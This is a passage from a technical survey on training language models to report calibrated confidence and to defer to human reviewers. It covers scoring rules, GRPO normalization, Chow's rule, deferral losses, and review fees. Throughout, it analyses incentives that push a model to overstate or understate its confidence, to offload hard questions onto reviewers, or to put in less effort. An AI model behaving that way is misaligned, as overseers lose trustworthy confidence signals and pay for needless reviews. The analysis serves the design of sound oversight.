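The Örebro rule could suit a review system because it penalizes overstated confidence more than understated confidence. If p = 0.7, reporting 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while reporting 0.5 lowers it by 0.05. Under the Brier reward, both reports lower it by 0.04. A model that isn't sure of its own p therefore does better under the Örebro rule by reporting lower confidence, which sends more of its doubtful answers to the expert.

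Tan and colleagues ordered eight non-hackable rewards from the correctness reward, which doesn't restrain overconfidence, to the Örebro rule. The trained models' overconfidence mostly followed this order, decreasing toward the Örebro rule. The exception was Qwen 3 on DeepMath, which often failed to produce output in the required format. The differences between models are tendencies, so a designer couldn't use them to set a precise margin of caution.

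The same family of rewards connects RLCR with the error penalties of Kalai and colleagues. In effect, the model takes many copies of the exam at once, each with a different threshold t and a penalty of t/(1 − t). If it states a confidence of c, it answers in every copy with a threshold below c and declines in the rest. Tan and colleagues prove that the weighted total is non-hackable in the weaker sense, whatever weights the designer gives the copies. Conversely, every reward that meets their weaker conditions has this form, apart from fixed rewards for right and wrong answers. Equal weights produce the Örebro rule, and weights of 2(1 − t) produce RLCR.

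According to Tan and colleagues, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains models with rewards of this kind. Using many thresholds seems to matter. Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a single threshold, using a reward of 0.5 for declining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When they later asked this model to state its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, not much better than the 0.37 for the model trained with the correctness reward.

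### How normalization can undo a proper rule

A reward that encourages honest confidence reports in theory can still train a model to misreport its confidence, because the training algorithm may transform the reward before using it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples several responses to each question and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. In its original form, it then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found that GRPO makes models overconfident when outcomes are partly random.

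Two forecasts of the same event show how this can happen. Suppose the event has a 60% chance, and the group contains one report of 0.6 and one of 0.7. Under the Brier reward, as before, the report of 0.7 gains 0.07 if the event happens and loses 0.13 if it doesn't, so the honest report is slightly ahead on average. But dividing by the standard deviation turns both gaps into the same size. After the division, the report of 0.7 gets +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't, which averages to

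0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.2.

Training now favors a report of 0.7 over 0.6 and, by the same arithmetic, 0.8 over 0.7. The Brier reward has become something like the linear score, which pushes every report above 0.5 toward certainty.

In question answering, the responses in a group can give different answers, so the effect is weaker. It returns when every answer in a group is correct, because the responses then differ only in stated confidence. With p = 0.7 and eight independent responses, about 6% of groups are entirely correct and almost none are entirely wrong, so little offsets the upward push on stated confidence.

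Leaving out the division removes the problem, because subtracting an average doesn't change which report earns more. Damani et al. and Tan et al. both left it out. Anyone who adds a confidence reward to an existing training setup has to check for the division and for any clipping or rescaling that depends on the outcome.

### Every answer had a verdict, and none went to review

In all of these training experiments, a program marked every answer against a known solution. Damani and colleagues kept only math problems with numerical answers, because marking errors can make training unstable. Tan and colleagues tried to remove yes/no questions from DeepMath, partly because a fair mark would often require checking a proof. Such hard-to-mark questions are the kind a developer would most want an expert to review. The trained models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

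Low confidence affected only the model's score. No expert reviewed the doubtful answers, and no model received credit for a correction. If only reviewed answers had verdicts, the confidence reward could not be computed for answers with confidence above the review threshold.

Giving the model credit for the expert's corrections would again reward deliberate errors. Suppose a perfect expert corrects every answer reported below 0.8, the task reward depends on the corrected text, and the Brier reward depends on the model's original answer. An honest attempt with p = 0.7 earns 1 for the corrected text and loses 0.21 on average on the Brier reward, for a total of 0.79. An honest attempt with p = 0.95 skips review and earns 0.90 on average. A nonsense answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 1, because the expert corrects it and the accurate confidence report incurs no Brier penalty.

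## Reject-option and learning-to-defer losses

The nonsense answer earned a full task reward because the model paid nothing for the expert's work. Research on classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, has charged for such help for decades. In the simplest scheme, a classifier can decline to answer at a fixed cost d, while a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one costs nothing. By the same comparison of costs that set the running example's threshold, declining is cheaper whenever

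1 − p > d.

This is *Chow's rule*, which Chow (1970) analyzed in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. With d = 0.2, the threshold is again 0.8.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how often the classifier declines at each threshold. Raising the threshold slightly removes answers with p close to t, and about 1 − t of those are wrong. If raising it from 0.79 to 0.80 makes the classifier decline another 2% of questions, the share of all questions with a wrong answer falls by about 0.4 percentage points. An overseer could estimate the error rate by adding up these changes across thresholds, without checking any answers, but only if the probabilities are accurate.

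The designer has to know d in advance. In *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) give the example of a medical diagnosis, where declining leads to extra tests and perhaps a delay in treatment, and these consequences determine d. They add that d is also the highest chance of error the designer will tolerate on an answered case. Designers who can't put a value on declining can instead require a guaranteed error rate on the questions the classifier answers, an approach that Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) study in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*.

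### When the expert can be wrong

Chow's rule ignores what happens after the classifier declines. *Learning to defer* adds an expert whose answer replaces the model's. Let e be the expert's chance of being right on this case, and let d now be the fee for asking. Keeping the case costs 1 − p on average, and handing it over costs (1 − e) + d, so the model should hand it over when

e − d > p.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that this comparison is optimal when asking is free, and note that a fee is easy to add. The *deferral loss* for one case is

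(1 − r) × [model wrong] + r × ([expert wrong] + d),

where r is 1 if the model hands the case over and 0 if it keeps it, and each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false.

Suppose the model is unsure, with p = 0.6, and the fee is 0.2.

| Expert's chance of being right | Cost of keeping | Cost of handing over | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Hand over |
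| 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.35 | Hand over |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Keep |

Chow's rule would send all three cases to the expert, because 0.6 is below 0.8. That is a mistake in the last row, where the expert is better than the model but not by enough to justify the fee. If the expert were right only half the time, the model should keep the case even if asking were free.

Jain and colleagues' fact-checking results show that this can matter with real people. On the sentences where the AI was least confident, human raters beat it by only about 11 percentage points, so handing those sentences over is worthwhile on average only if a review costs less than about 11% as much as an error. A threshold of 0.8 assumes a review costs 20% as much.

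The same comparison works when the expert corrects the model's answer instead of replacing it. For the imperfect reviewer in the earlier example, e = 0.95p + 0.6(1 − p). With a fee of 0.2, review is worthwhile only when p is below about 0.62. A designer who kept the threshold at 0.8 would pay for reviews that cost more than they save.

Deferral can also lose accuracy because it uses either the model's answer or the expert's, without combining what they know. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) describes a task with four labels, one for each combination of two yes/no facts. The model sees one fact and the expert sees the other, so each is right half the time, and no deferral rule can be right more than half the time on average. A model that receives the expert's fact as an extra input is always right. A reviewer may get some of this benefit by seeing the model's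 answer before correcting it, which a pure handover doesn't allow.

### Why training uses a substitute

The deferral loss is hard to minimize directly. It counts mistakes, so a tiny change to a classifier's weights usually changes no decision and leaves the loss unchanged. The usual training method adjusts weights by following the slope of the loss, which here is almost always zero.

Finding a good classifier and deferral rule together can be computationally hard, even in simple cases. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, study the simplest version, in which one straight boundary separates the classifier's two answers and another separates the cases it keeps from those it hands over. They prove that when some pair of boundaries makes no mistakes, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair with an error rate even slightly below 50%, unless the complexity classes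 NP and RP are equal, which most experts believe they are not. Without deferral, an efficient algorithm can find a perfect boundary if one exists.

The proof uses an expert who always answers "no". The combined system then answers "yes" only if the first boundary puts a case on the "yes" side and the second keeps it from the expert. Researchers already knew that finding two boundaries that jointly mark out the "yes" cases is hard. Mozannar and colleagues also give an exact method for straight boundaries, but it works only for moderately sized problems.

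Most work therefore trains on a *surrogate*, a smoother loss that stands in for the real one. A surrogate is *consistent* if minimizing it over all possible models also minimizes the real loss. Reinforcement learning on a language model can work without a surrogate, because the model samples its outputs and its average reward changes smoothly with their probabilities. Training can follow the gradient of that average reward, but it may not reach the best combination of answers and handovers.

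### Adding a "defer" class

Mozannar and Sontag build their surrogate from cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers. An ordinary classifier divides a total share of 1 among the possible labels, and cross-entropy charges it −ln s, where s is the share on the right label. This is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. They add one more option, "defer", which competes with the labels for the total share. The loss is

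−ln s(right label) − [expert right] × ln s(defer).

When the expert is wrong on a training case, only the first term remains, and training raises the right label's share and lowers that of "defer". When the expert is right, both terms apply, and training raises the shares of the right label and "defer" and lowers those of the wrong labels. The model hands a case to the expert if "defer" has the largest share.

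The loss is lowest when each label's share is its probability divided by 1 + e, and the share on "defer" is e/(1 + e). Since all the shares have the same divisor, "defer" has the largest share exactly when e is greater than the probability of the best label. For example, if two labels have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and e = 0.7, the shares are 0.35 and 0.24 for the labels and 0.41 for "defer", so the model defers. If e = 0.5, the shares are 0.40 and 0.27 for the labels and 0.33 for "defer", so the model answers with the first label.

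A fee reduces the weight on the second term. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) describes a general version that multiplies the term by 1 minus the total cost of deferring. With a perfect expert and a fee of 0.2, the multiplier is 0.8, and the model hands over every case with p below 0.8, as it would under Chow's rule.

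Consistency is a promise about a search over all possible models, and a real search covers only some of them. Mozannar and colleagues construct a case in which a perfect pair of straight boundaries exists, but training with the earlier surrogates doesn't find it. One weakness is visible in the formula. When the expert is right, the two terms compete for share, and their sum can't fall below 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, even if the model is certain to make a good decision. Their replacement,

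−2 ln(s(right label) + [expert right] × s(defer)),

falls to zero as soon as the whole share is on options that lead to the right answer. They couldn't establish whether this loss was also consistent in the general sense, and Mao and colleagues later proved that it is.

### Training the model and the deferral rule together

A designer can train the classifier for accuracy first and add a deferral rule afterwards, or train the two jointly. Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which this choice matters. The data contain a large group of cases that the expert always gets right and a smaller group that a straight boundary can separate. A classifier limited to one straight boundary and trained alone has to fit both groups and probably separates neither. With joint training, it can leave the large group to the expert and use its boundary on the small one.

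The advantage of joint training shrinks as classifiers become more flexible. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, measure flexibility by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For the least favorable data and expert, they prove that the extra error from training in two stages lies between

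1 ÷ (classifier's dimension + 1) and rule's dimension ÷ classifier's dimension,

if the designer chooses the best families of those dimensions. With dimensions of 1,000 for the classifier and 10 for the rule, the gap is between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. A large language model is far more flexible than the classifiers in these examples, so the case for joint training on grounds of limited capacity is weaker.

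Two-stage training can also make better use of data. Joint training needs the expert's answer to every case it learns from, and Charusaie and colleagues point out that these answers are scarce, while labeled cases are plentiful. The two-stage method can train the classifier on all the labeled cases and use the expert's answers only to train the deferral rule.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, raise a more practical objection. A jointly trained classifier performs worst, by design, on the cases it would normally hand over, and it has to answer those cases itself if the experts are unavailable.

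Joint training also doesn't penalize the model for being wrong on a case it hands over. In this respect, it is like giving the model credit for corrected text minus a fee for review. A correct fee makes the model ask for review at the right times, but it doesn't give the model a reason to do its best first. In the earlier example with a perfect expert and a Brier reward, a fee of 0.2 lowers the total for a nonsense answer from 1 to 0.8. An honest attempt with p = 0.95 skips review and earns 0.90, so it now beats nonsense. But an honest attempt with p = 0.7 falls from 0.79 to 0.59, and nonsense still earns more than an honest attempt for every p below about 0.89.

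### One side of a threshold

The deferral loss depends on a stated confidence only through the decision to keep or hand over, which is enough for the overseer's decision. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, observe that with d = 0.2, knowing whether p is above 0.88 or above 0.96 doesn't change anything, because the classifier should answer either way. They therefore train classifiers to determine only whether p is above the threshold, without estimating p itself. Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues (2008), in *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option*, instead use a loss that estimates probabilities, but only near the thresholds.

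When the expert is perfect, the fee d therefore acts as a scoring rule with a single confidence threshold at 1 − d. Bartlett and Wegkamp's surrogate loss reflects the same threshold. It is (1 − d)/d times as steep for answers on the wrong side of the boundary, a factor of 4 when d = 0.2. Kalai and colleagues' marking scheme likewise needs a penalty of 4 per error to set the threshold at 0.8.

To minimize Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate, the model has to estimate p itself, whereas for the loss it replaces, the model only needs to know which side of the threshold p is on. At the surrogate's minimum, p equals the largest label share divided by the total share of all the labels, and e equals the share on "defer" divided by that same total. In the example with e = 0.5, these are 0.40/0.67 = 0.6 and 0.33/0.67 = 0.5. The estimate of e is less reliable in practice. If the share on "defer" is above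 one half, the formula gives an expert accuracy above 100%, and Alves and colleagues cite work by Verma and Nalisnick showing that the surrogate's estimates of expert accuracy are miscalibrated.

Honest reporting is optimal under the deferral loss because the model's loss matches the overseer's. Suppose each review by a perfect reviewer adds 0.2 to the overseer's loss, and answers with reported confidence below 0.8 are reviewed, but training adds only 0.05 to the model's loss per review. An answer with p = 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.1 if the model reports honestly and skips review, and 0.05 if it reports 0.79 and gets reviewed. Training then favors understated confidence for every p from 0.8 to 0.95. If the review penalty in training is 0.4 instead, an answer with p = 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.4 with an honest report and 0.3 with an exaggerated one, so training favors overstatement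 for every p from 0.6 to 0.8. In both cases, training favors misreporting only where review would lower one party's expected loss and raise the other's, so an error of 0.01 in the penalty affects only answers within 0.01 of the threshold.

### When the fee is too low

Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) varied the penalty for deferring to a human in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*. A concept bottleneck model first predicts features that people can understand, such as the shape of a bird's bill, and then uses them to predict a label. Their version can defer either kind of prediction. On artificial data with a perfect human expert, the system deferred every label prediction when the penalty was below 0.05, so its 100% accuracy came entirely from the human.

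As the fee rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the share of final predictions the model made itself rose from about 30% to about 83%. A comparison model without the intermediate features made 6% and 55% at the same fees. On photographs of birds, again with perfect experts for the final label, the system left nearly everything to the human at fees up to 0.05, but made 75% of the final predictions itself at 0.10 and 89% at 0.50.

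If the expert is perfect and there is no fee, handing over any case with p below 1 reduces the expected loss. At a fee of 0.05, the model should still hand over every case with p below 0.95. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues describe the behavior at low fees as over-reliance, but it minimizes the expected loss and is excessive only relative to a cost that the fee leaves out.

A low fee doesn't always have this effect. On a set of small everyday photographs, the system made 81.6% of the final predictions itself even when consulting the experts was free, with an accuracy of 98.4%. The paper gives conflicting descriptions of how accurate the experts were on those images, so the reason is unclear. The systems tested were image classifiers with a built-in option to defer, and a language model may respond differently to a consultation fee.

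### Budgets and queues

If an overseer knows how many reviews the experts can do but not what each one costs, the designer can replace the fee with a limit on the share of cases sent to experts. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues prove that the best rule under such a limit is to ask for expert input on the cases where it would reduce the expected loss most, until the limit is reached.

The cutoff acts as a penalty on each review. In the earlier batch of 1,000 answers, review by a perfect expert reduces the expected number of errors by 0.05 for each of the 400 easy answers, 0.3 for each of the 300 middling ones and 0.7 for each of the 300 hard ones. A budget of 300 reviews should go entirely to the hard answers, and any penalty between 0.3 and 0.7 would have the same effect. A budget of 600 corresponds to a penalty between 0.05 and 0.3. If training still used a penalty of 0.2 when the experts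 had time for only 300 reviews, the model would send them 600 answers.

When there are several experts, each may have a separate workload limit. Alves and colleagues simulated nine fraud analysts and estimated each one's chance of being right, using only one analyst's answer per training case. A program then found the assignment that minimized the total cost of errors within those limits. This reduced the cost by an average of 8.4% across their scenarios compared with other methods. They apply the limits only when the system is running, because analysts have days off and work different shifts. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) instead estimates each agent's ability during operation, while enforcing long-run workload limits. It distinguishes these limits from a monetary budget, under which one cheap and capable agent could receive every task.

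The fee for asking an expert can also change from hour to hour. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) argues that a fixed fee suits crowdsourcing but not a company with a small pool of experts, where the fee has to reflect how long each new case delays the cases behind it. That delay grows with the backlog. Demand for review also tends to rise when the AI becomes less reliable, so the queue is longest when the system most needs its experts. The experts' accuracy may change too, and *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets it depend on how much work the person has already done. In the earlier example with p = 0.6 and a fee of 0.2, the model should stop handing over such cases once the expert's accuracy falls below 80%.

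Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive the best rule for deferring a language model's questions to experts who have a queue. The system should defer when the model's chance of being right is below a threshold that depends on the backlog and the time remaining. In their main experiments, the loss was 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question, and the experts finished a question in 35% of rounds. The threshold would be 0.75 under Chow's rule, but it is at most about 0.69 under their formula, even with an empty queue, and it falls as the queue grows.

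If the threshold can change, that is a good reason to ask the model for a probability instead of a decision. A model that has learned only whether an answer's probability of being correct is above or below 0.8 doesn't provide enough information to apply a threshold of 0.6.

### Labels for every training case

Standard methods for learning to defer assume that each training case comes with both the right label and the expert's own answer. Mozannar and colleagues stress that these are separate. For a chest X-ray, the label might be the consensus of three or more radiologists, while the expert's answer comes from a radiologist who had no part in that consensus.

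A review system often has only the reviewer's verdict, and may use it as both the true label and the reviewer's prediction. The two then match in every reviewed case, so the loss treats the reviewer as perfect. With a penalty of 0.2 for deferring, the model learns to defer every case where its probability p of being correct is below 0.8, even if the reviewer is no more accurate than the model on those cases.

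*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method that needs fewer expert answers. For each training case, the method consults one randomly chosen expert or none. It gives more weight to answers that were less likely to be collected, so that the average still represents all the cases. The method matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the expert queries, but it still needs the correct label for every case.

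The first term of the deferral loss penalizes the model for errors on the cases it keeps. When review is the only source of labels, this term cannot be computed, because nobody checks those cases. If the pipeline accepts unchecked answers as correct, the deferral penalty adds to the incentive to overstate confidence, because the model is penalized whenever it defers and never when it keeps a wrong answer.

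Saketos and colleagues' method needs no labels for unreviewed answers. It measures confidence by how many of 20 sampled answers agree, and uses completed reviews to estimate the model's accuracy at each level of agreement. With a simple average, a few early reviews that happened to find correct answers at some level could make the system stop sending such answers to review, and so never collect the evidence that would correct its estimate. The method instead uses a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, which rises as reviews accumulate, so it keeps sending answers to review at levels with few reviews.

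They tested the method on two mathematics datasets and one of medical exam questions, with two small Qwen models. A less cautious variant had the lowest excess cost, relative to a policy given the true accuracies, in all six combinations of dataset and model. On the medical questions, agreement was a weak indicator of accuracy, and even when all 20 answers agreed, the models were right only 79% and 68% of the time. Taking the agreement score at face value on those questions led to 20 to 65 times the excess cost of the best method. On mathematics, where agreement was more informative, taking the score at face value did about as well as the cautious version.

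The method assumes the experts are always right. It also leaves the language model unchanged, so the confidence signal can't adapt to the rule that uses it.

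## Offloading hard cases onto human reviewers

A model in training can adapt to the rule that decides which answers go to human review. If training rewards it for the expert's corrected answer, it can get more reward by leaving hard questions to the expert, which is known as *offloading*. A penalty for each review limits this, but experts fix only some of the errors they see, so the right penalty depends on how reliable they are.

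### Setting the fee

Suppose an unreviewed answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a reviewed answer earns 1 if the final text is right. The reviewer never spoils a right answer and repairs a fixed share of the wrong ones, the repair rate. Asking for review, for example by reporting a confidence below 0.8, then changes the model's average reward by

repair × (1 − p) − fee.

The model gains by asking when p is below 1 − fee ÷ repair. To put this switch at the threshold t, the designer sets

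fee = repair × (1 − t).

If the reviewer repairs 90% of errors and the threshold is 0.8, the fee is 0.18. By asking for review, the model then gains 0.09 on average when p = 0.7 and loses 0.09 on average when p = 0.9.

A wrong estimate of the repair rate moves the switch. The table shows where it falls if the designer charges 0.18.

| True repair rate | The model gains by asking when p is below |
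|---|---|
| 100% | 0.82 |
| 90% | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.40 |
| 18% or less | never |

If the reviewer corrects only 60% of errors, a model with p = 0.75 loses 0.03 on average by going to review, so it does better by overstating its confidence. The fee needs to be even lower if reviewers sometimes change right answers to wrong ones. For the earlier reviewer, who preserves 95% of right answers and corrects 60% of wrong ones, a fee of 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08 makes review worthwhile for the model only when p is below 0.8.

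The repair rate probably falls as questions get harder. Suppose the reviewer repairs 90% of errors near the threshold but only 15% on questions where p = 0.1. At a fee of 0.18, sending the hard questions to review loses 0.045 on average. The model then sends its middling answers to review and reports high confidence in its worst ones. Review might not be worthwhile for those questions anyway, but the overseer loses the warning that the answers are unreliable.

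A designer can avoid estimating the repair rate by charging the true cost of a review, as the deferral loss does, but then has to set the review threshold at the switch, the confidence above which the model scores better without review. With a fee of 0.2 and a repair rate of 60%, the switch is at about 0.67. If the system still reviewed everything below 0.8, the model would have a reason to exaggerate its confidence in answers between 0.67 and 0.8.

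### The loss of effort

Even with the right fee, the model has less incentive to do its best before asking for review. Suppose more careful reasoning would raise p from 0.5 to 0.8. Without review, the average reward rises by 0.30. If a reviewer repairs 90% of errors and the model gets the credit, the average reward rises only from 0.95 to 0.98, a gain of 0.03. The fee lowers both averages equally, so it doesn't change this gain.

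In general, crediting corrections multiplies the reward for extra accuracy by 1 − repair while the answer still goes to review, so better reviewers weaken the incentive more. An improvement large enough to avoid review earns more, but still less than it would if there were no review. With a fee of 0.18, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 gains 0.13, compared with 0.40 without review.

Other incentives can easily outweigh a small gain from careful work. If the pipeline also penalizes long outputs and the extra reasoning lowers the reward by 0.05, careful work still raises the net reward without review but lowers it with review. The small gain is also harder for training to detect. Without review, it takes about 18 answers of each kind to separate the average rewards of 0.50 and 0.80 by twice the standard error. With review, the averages are 0.95 and 0.98, and separating them takes about 300 of each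 kind.

### Rewarding agreement with the first draft

Ye studies the same loss of effort in organizations, where an analyst's careful work disappears into a report that others have revised. Suppose effort raises the chance that the first report is right by Δ. Paying for a correct final report then rewards that effort by

Δ × (preservation − repair),

and paying for agreement between the first and final reports rewards it by

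Δ × (preservation + repair − 1).

If both amounts are positive, agreement motivates at least as much as correctness exactly when the repair rate is at least one half.

A right first report leads to a right final report with probability equal to preservation, and a wrong first report does so with probability equal to repair. Effort raises the probability of a right first report by Δ, which gives the first formula. A right first report also agrees with the final one with probability equal to preservation, but a wrong one agrees only if review fails to repair it, which has probability 1 − repair and gives the second formula. Preservation appears in both formulas, so it cancels when they are compared, leaving 2 × repair ≥ 1.

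The algebra holds, but it assumes only two possible answers, so changing a wrong answer always makes it right. When answers are open-ended, a reviewer can replace one mistake with another. The condition then becomes that the chance of correcting a wrong answer plus the chance of changing it at all is at least 1. A reviewer who changes every wrong answer but corrects only 40% of them meets this condition, even though that is less than half.

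The next table applies the two-answer formulas to the model that could raise p from 0.5 to 0.8. The last column shows the reward for effort when the pipeline scores the first draft directly.

| Reviewer | Correct final text | Agreement | First draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserves 100%, repairs 90% | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Preserves 95%, repairs 60% | 0.105 | 0.165 | 0.30 |
| Preserves 95%, repairs 30% | 0.195 | 0.075 | 0.30 |
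| Approves everything | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

Ye proves that scoring the first report directly motivates effort at least as much as any later record can. Agreement between the first report and the final version is useful when the organization has both but never learns the truth. It becomes useless when reviewers approve everything, because good and bad first reports then match the final version equally often.

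As more reviewers are added, effort on the first report does less to raise the chance of a correct final report and more to raise the chance of agreement. In Ye's numerical example, effort raises the first report's accuracy from 55% to 65%, and each reviewer sees only the previous report and one new piece of evidence. After one reviewer, effort raises the chance of a correct final report by 5.7 percentage points and the chance of agreement by 1.8. After three reviewers, the increases are 2.7 and 3.2 points, and after ten they are 0.7 and 4.5.

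The model takes the reviewers' skill as given and leaves out confidence scores, so it doesn't cover honest reporting. In it, the analyst can influence reviewers only through the report's verdict, but a language model rewarded for agreement could also gain by writing answers that look too polished or too complicated to change.

### Asking when every request loses points

The fee calculation assumes that the model responds to the fee. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do so when the prompt states the costs. Seven open-weight models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, were given 2,291 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the model could choose one of four answers or consult an expert, whose answer would replace its own. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer earned 0, whether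 the answer came from the model or the expert. Consulting the expert incurred a fixed fee and a waiting cost, even if the expert was wrong.

The prompts covered 54 conditions, formed from three levels of expert accuracy (60%, 80% and 95%), three fees (0, 0.1 and 0.2) and six waiting costs from 0 to 1.5. The researchers measured each model's confidence separately, without mentioning the expert, and calibrated it on other questions. A model that maximized its expected score would consult the expert whenever

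confidence < expert accuracy − fee − waiting cost.

When the penalty for waiting is highest, a model always scores better by answering the question itself, however unsure it is. Even a wrong answer from the model scores 0 points, while a right answer from the expert scores at most −0.5. All seven models still asked for help, on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials.

The models also responded weakly, or in the wrong direction, to smaller changes in the terms:

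- When the waiting cost rose from 0 to 0.1, the expected-score rule implied that asking should fall by 10.1 to 15.6 percentage points. In four models it rose by 12.0 to 14.4 points.
- When the expert's stated accuracy rose from 60% to 95% and help was free, asking should have risen by 42.0 to 72.4 points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6.
- When the prompt added that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, with no points at stake, asking rose by 0.7 to 23.0 points in five models.

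Models asked for help more often when their confidence was low. When waiting carried no penalty, they asked on 38.3% to 97.9% of the questions in their least confident tenth, compared with 0% to 52.0% in their most confident tenth. Their requests therefore partly reflected their need for help, but largely failed to account for the penalty for waiting.

Arithmetic seems to be part of the problem. In a separate test with no knowledge questions, the models picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time, but they chose the better action on only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials when given the accuracies and the cost. Stating both expected scores raised this to between 83.4% and 99.7%. This is hard to use as a remedy, because adding a similar table of scores to real questions made the models' own answers less accurate. In one set of science questions, the accuracy of three models' own answers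 fell by 5.6 to 35.6 points.

Some features of the design may have increased the asking rate. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning mode and chose only models that asked on 5% to 95% of questions when help was free and the expert was 80% accurate. Consulting was always option 5 in the main experiment, so a preference for that label could have raised the rate. When they rotated the labels in a test on 512 science questions, Gemma-4-E4B-it asked on 12.3% of questions at the highest cost, down from 56.0% in the main experiment. The questions and conditions also differed, so the labels may explain only part of this drop. Qwen3-4B still asked on 58.3%. In a wider comparison of 46 models from nine developers, 16 clearly asked more than half the time at the highest cost.

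Reasoning probably matters a good deal when a model decides whether to pass a case to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as passing the decision to a person, and scored how often they made the lower-cost choice. Stating the cost improved Qwen3.5-9B only from 62.0% to 63.9%, and reasoning alone left it at 61.9%, but the two together raised it to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 87.1% with both. These prompts also gave the model an estimate of its accuracy, so the task was easier than one in which the model must judge its own answers.

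You and colleagues observed excess asking when they prompted models that were already trained, so their study doesn't show that training on corrected answers produces this behavior. The models' existing tendencies could have many causes. The study does show that a designer can't rely on a fee written into a prompt. A fee in the training reward, by contrast, can change the model's behavior without the model doing any arithmetic.

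### Fine-tuning and an outside rule

You et al. also fine-tuned three of the models to make better consultation decisions, using three training methods. They measured *regret*, the average number of points a model loses per question by choosing the worse action. On new questions with costs in the range used for training, regret fell by 59% to 87%, from 0.100–0.129 to 0.016–0.041.

However, the decisions became less consistent after training. The researchers compared sets of three conditions with different accuracies and costs but the same expected score for consulting. A model's three decisions differed in 5% to 10% of these sets before training and in 11% to 31% afterwards. Training also failed to carry over to waiting costs above the training range in SmolLM3-3B, where regret increased, although it fell in the other two models.

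One of the methods directly maximized the expected score, which included credit for the expert's answer minus a penalty for asking. Giving the model this credit therefore doesn't have to make it ask too often, as long as the penalty is set correctly. But the method used a fixed estimate of the model's confidence and penalized changes to the model's answers, so it couldn't show whether the credit reduces the model's effort.

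A rule outside the model also improved decisions. In another experiment, eight models answered 2,000 trivia questions and could consult Qwen3-32B, which had a stated accuracy of 64%. The researchers kept both sets of answers fixed and had a program choose between them by comparing expected scores. This gained 0.180 to 0.273 points per question over the models' own choices. A simpler program, which used one accuracy figure for each model and ignored confidence on individual questions, gained 0.185 to 0.276. Most of the benefit therefore came from applying the stated scoring rules correctly. Confidence on individual questions added nothing useful, so this experiment doesn't show that a program could pick out the answers that most need review.

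DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had more success training a model to compare the costs. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on written calculations that took the stated accuracy, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with the cost of asking. The model then made the right decision in every test except one borderline case, and the tests included a type of task it hadn't seen in training. When it wasn't given the accuracy, it made up a figure and was right about 84% of the time. The training taught it to use a probability, which is a different skill from estimating one.

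### Reinforcement learning with help available

In the closest experiment to crediting a model for corrected text, Song, Ma and colleagues (2025, *EAPO*) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and let it consult up to three copies of a stronger 32-billion-parameter model. The reward depended on the final answer, whether or not the model had received help, and the published reward formula contains no penalty for asking for help.

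Early in training, the model consulted the experts heavily and wrote noticeably shorter responses than a model trained without experts. This is consistent with offloading, although the shorter responses could also reflect useful hints. The researchers then withdrew the help by giving the model an expert's reply with probability 1/s at training step s, so by step 100, 99% of its requests went unanswered. The model made fewer requests and its responses grew longer. Since asking had become nearly useless, the drop in requests is weak evidence of what the model would have done if help had remained available.

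Withdrawing the experts' help during training produced a stronger model. Working alone on three sets of competition problems, it averaged 64.07%, compared with 59.16% for the model trained without experts. A model given the same total amount of help at a constant rate averaged 59.65%. A slower withdrawal reached 62.82%, and a faster one 59.76%. Temporary help can therefore improve how a model performs alone, even when the reward credits the expert's work. A review system can't copy this schedule exactly, because it needs the experts to remain available after training.

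Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EdgeWise*, did charge for help. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to carry out programming tasks and hand individual steps to a larger model. A failed task earned 0. A successful one earned

1 + 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1 × calls),

so success was worth 2 with no calls, 1.67 with five and 1.5 with ten.

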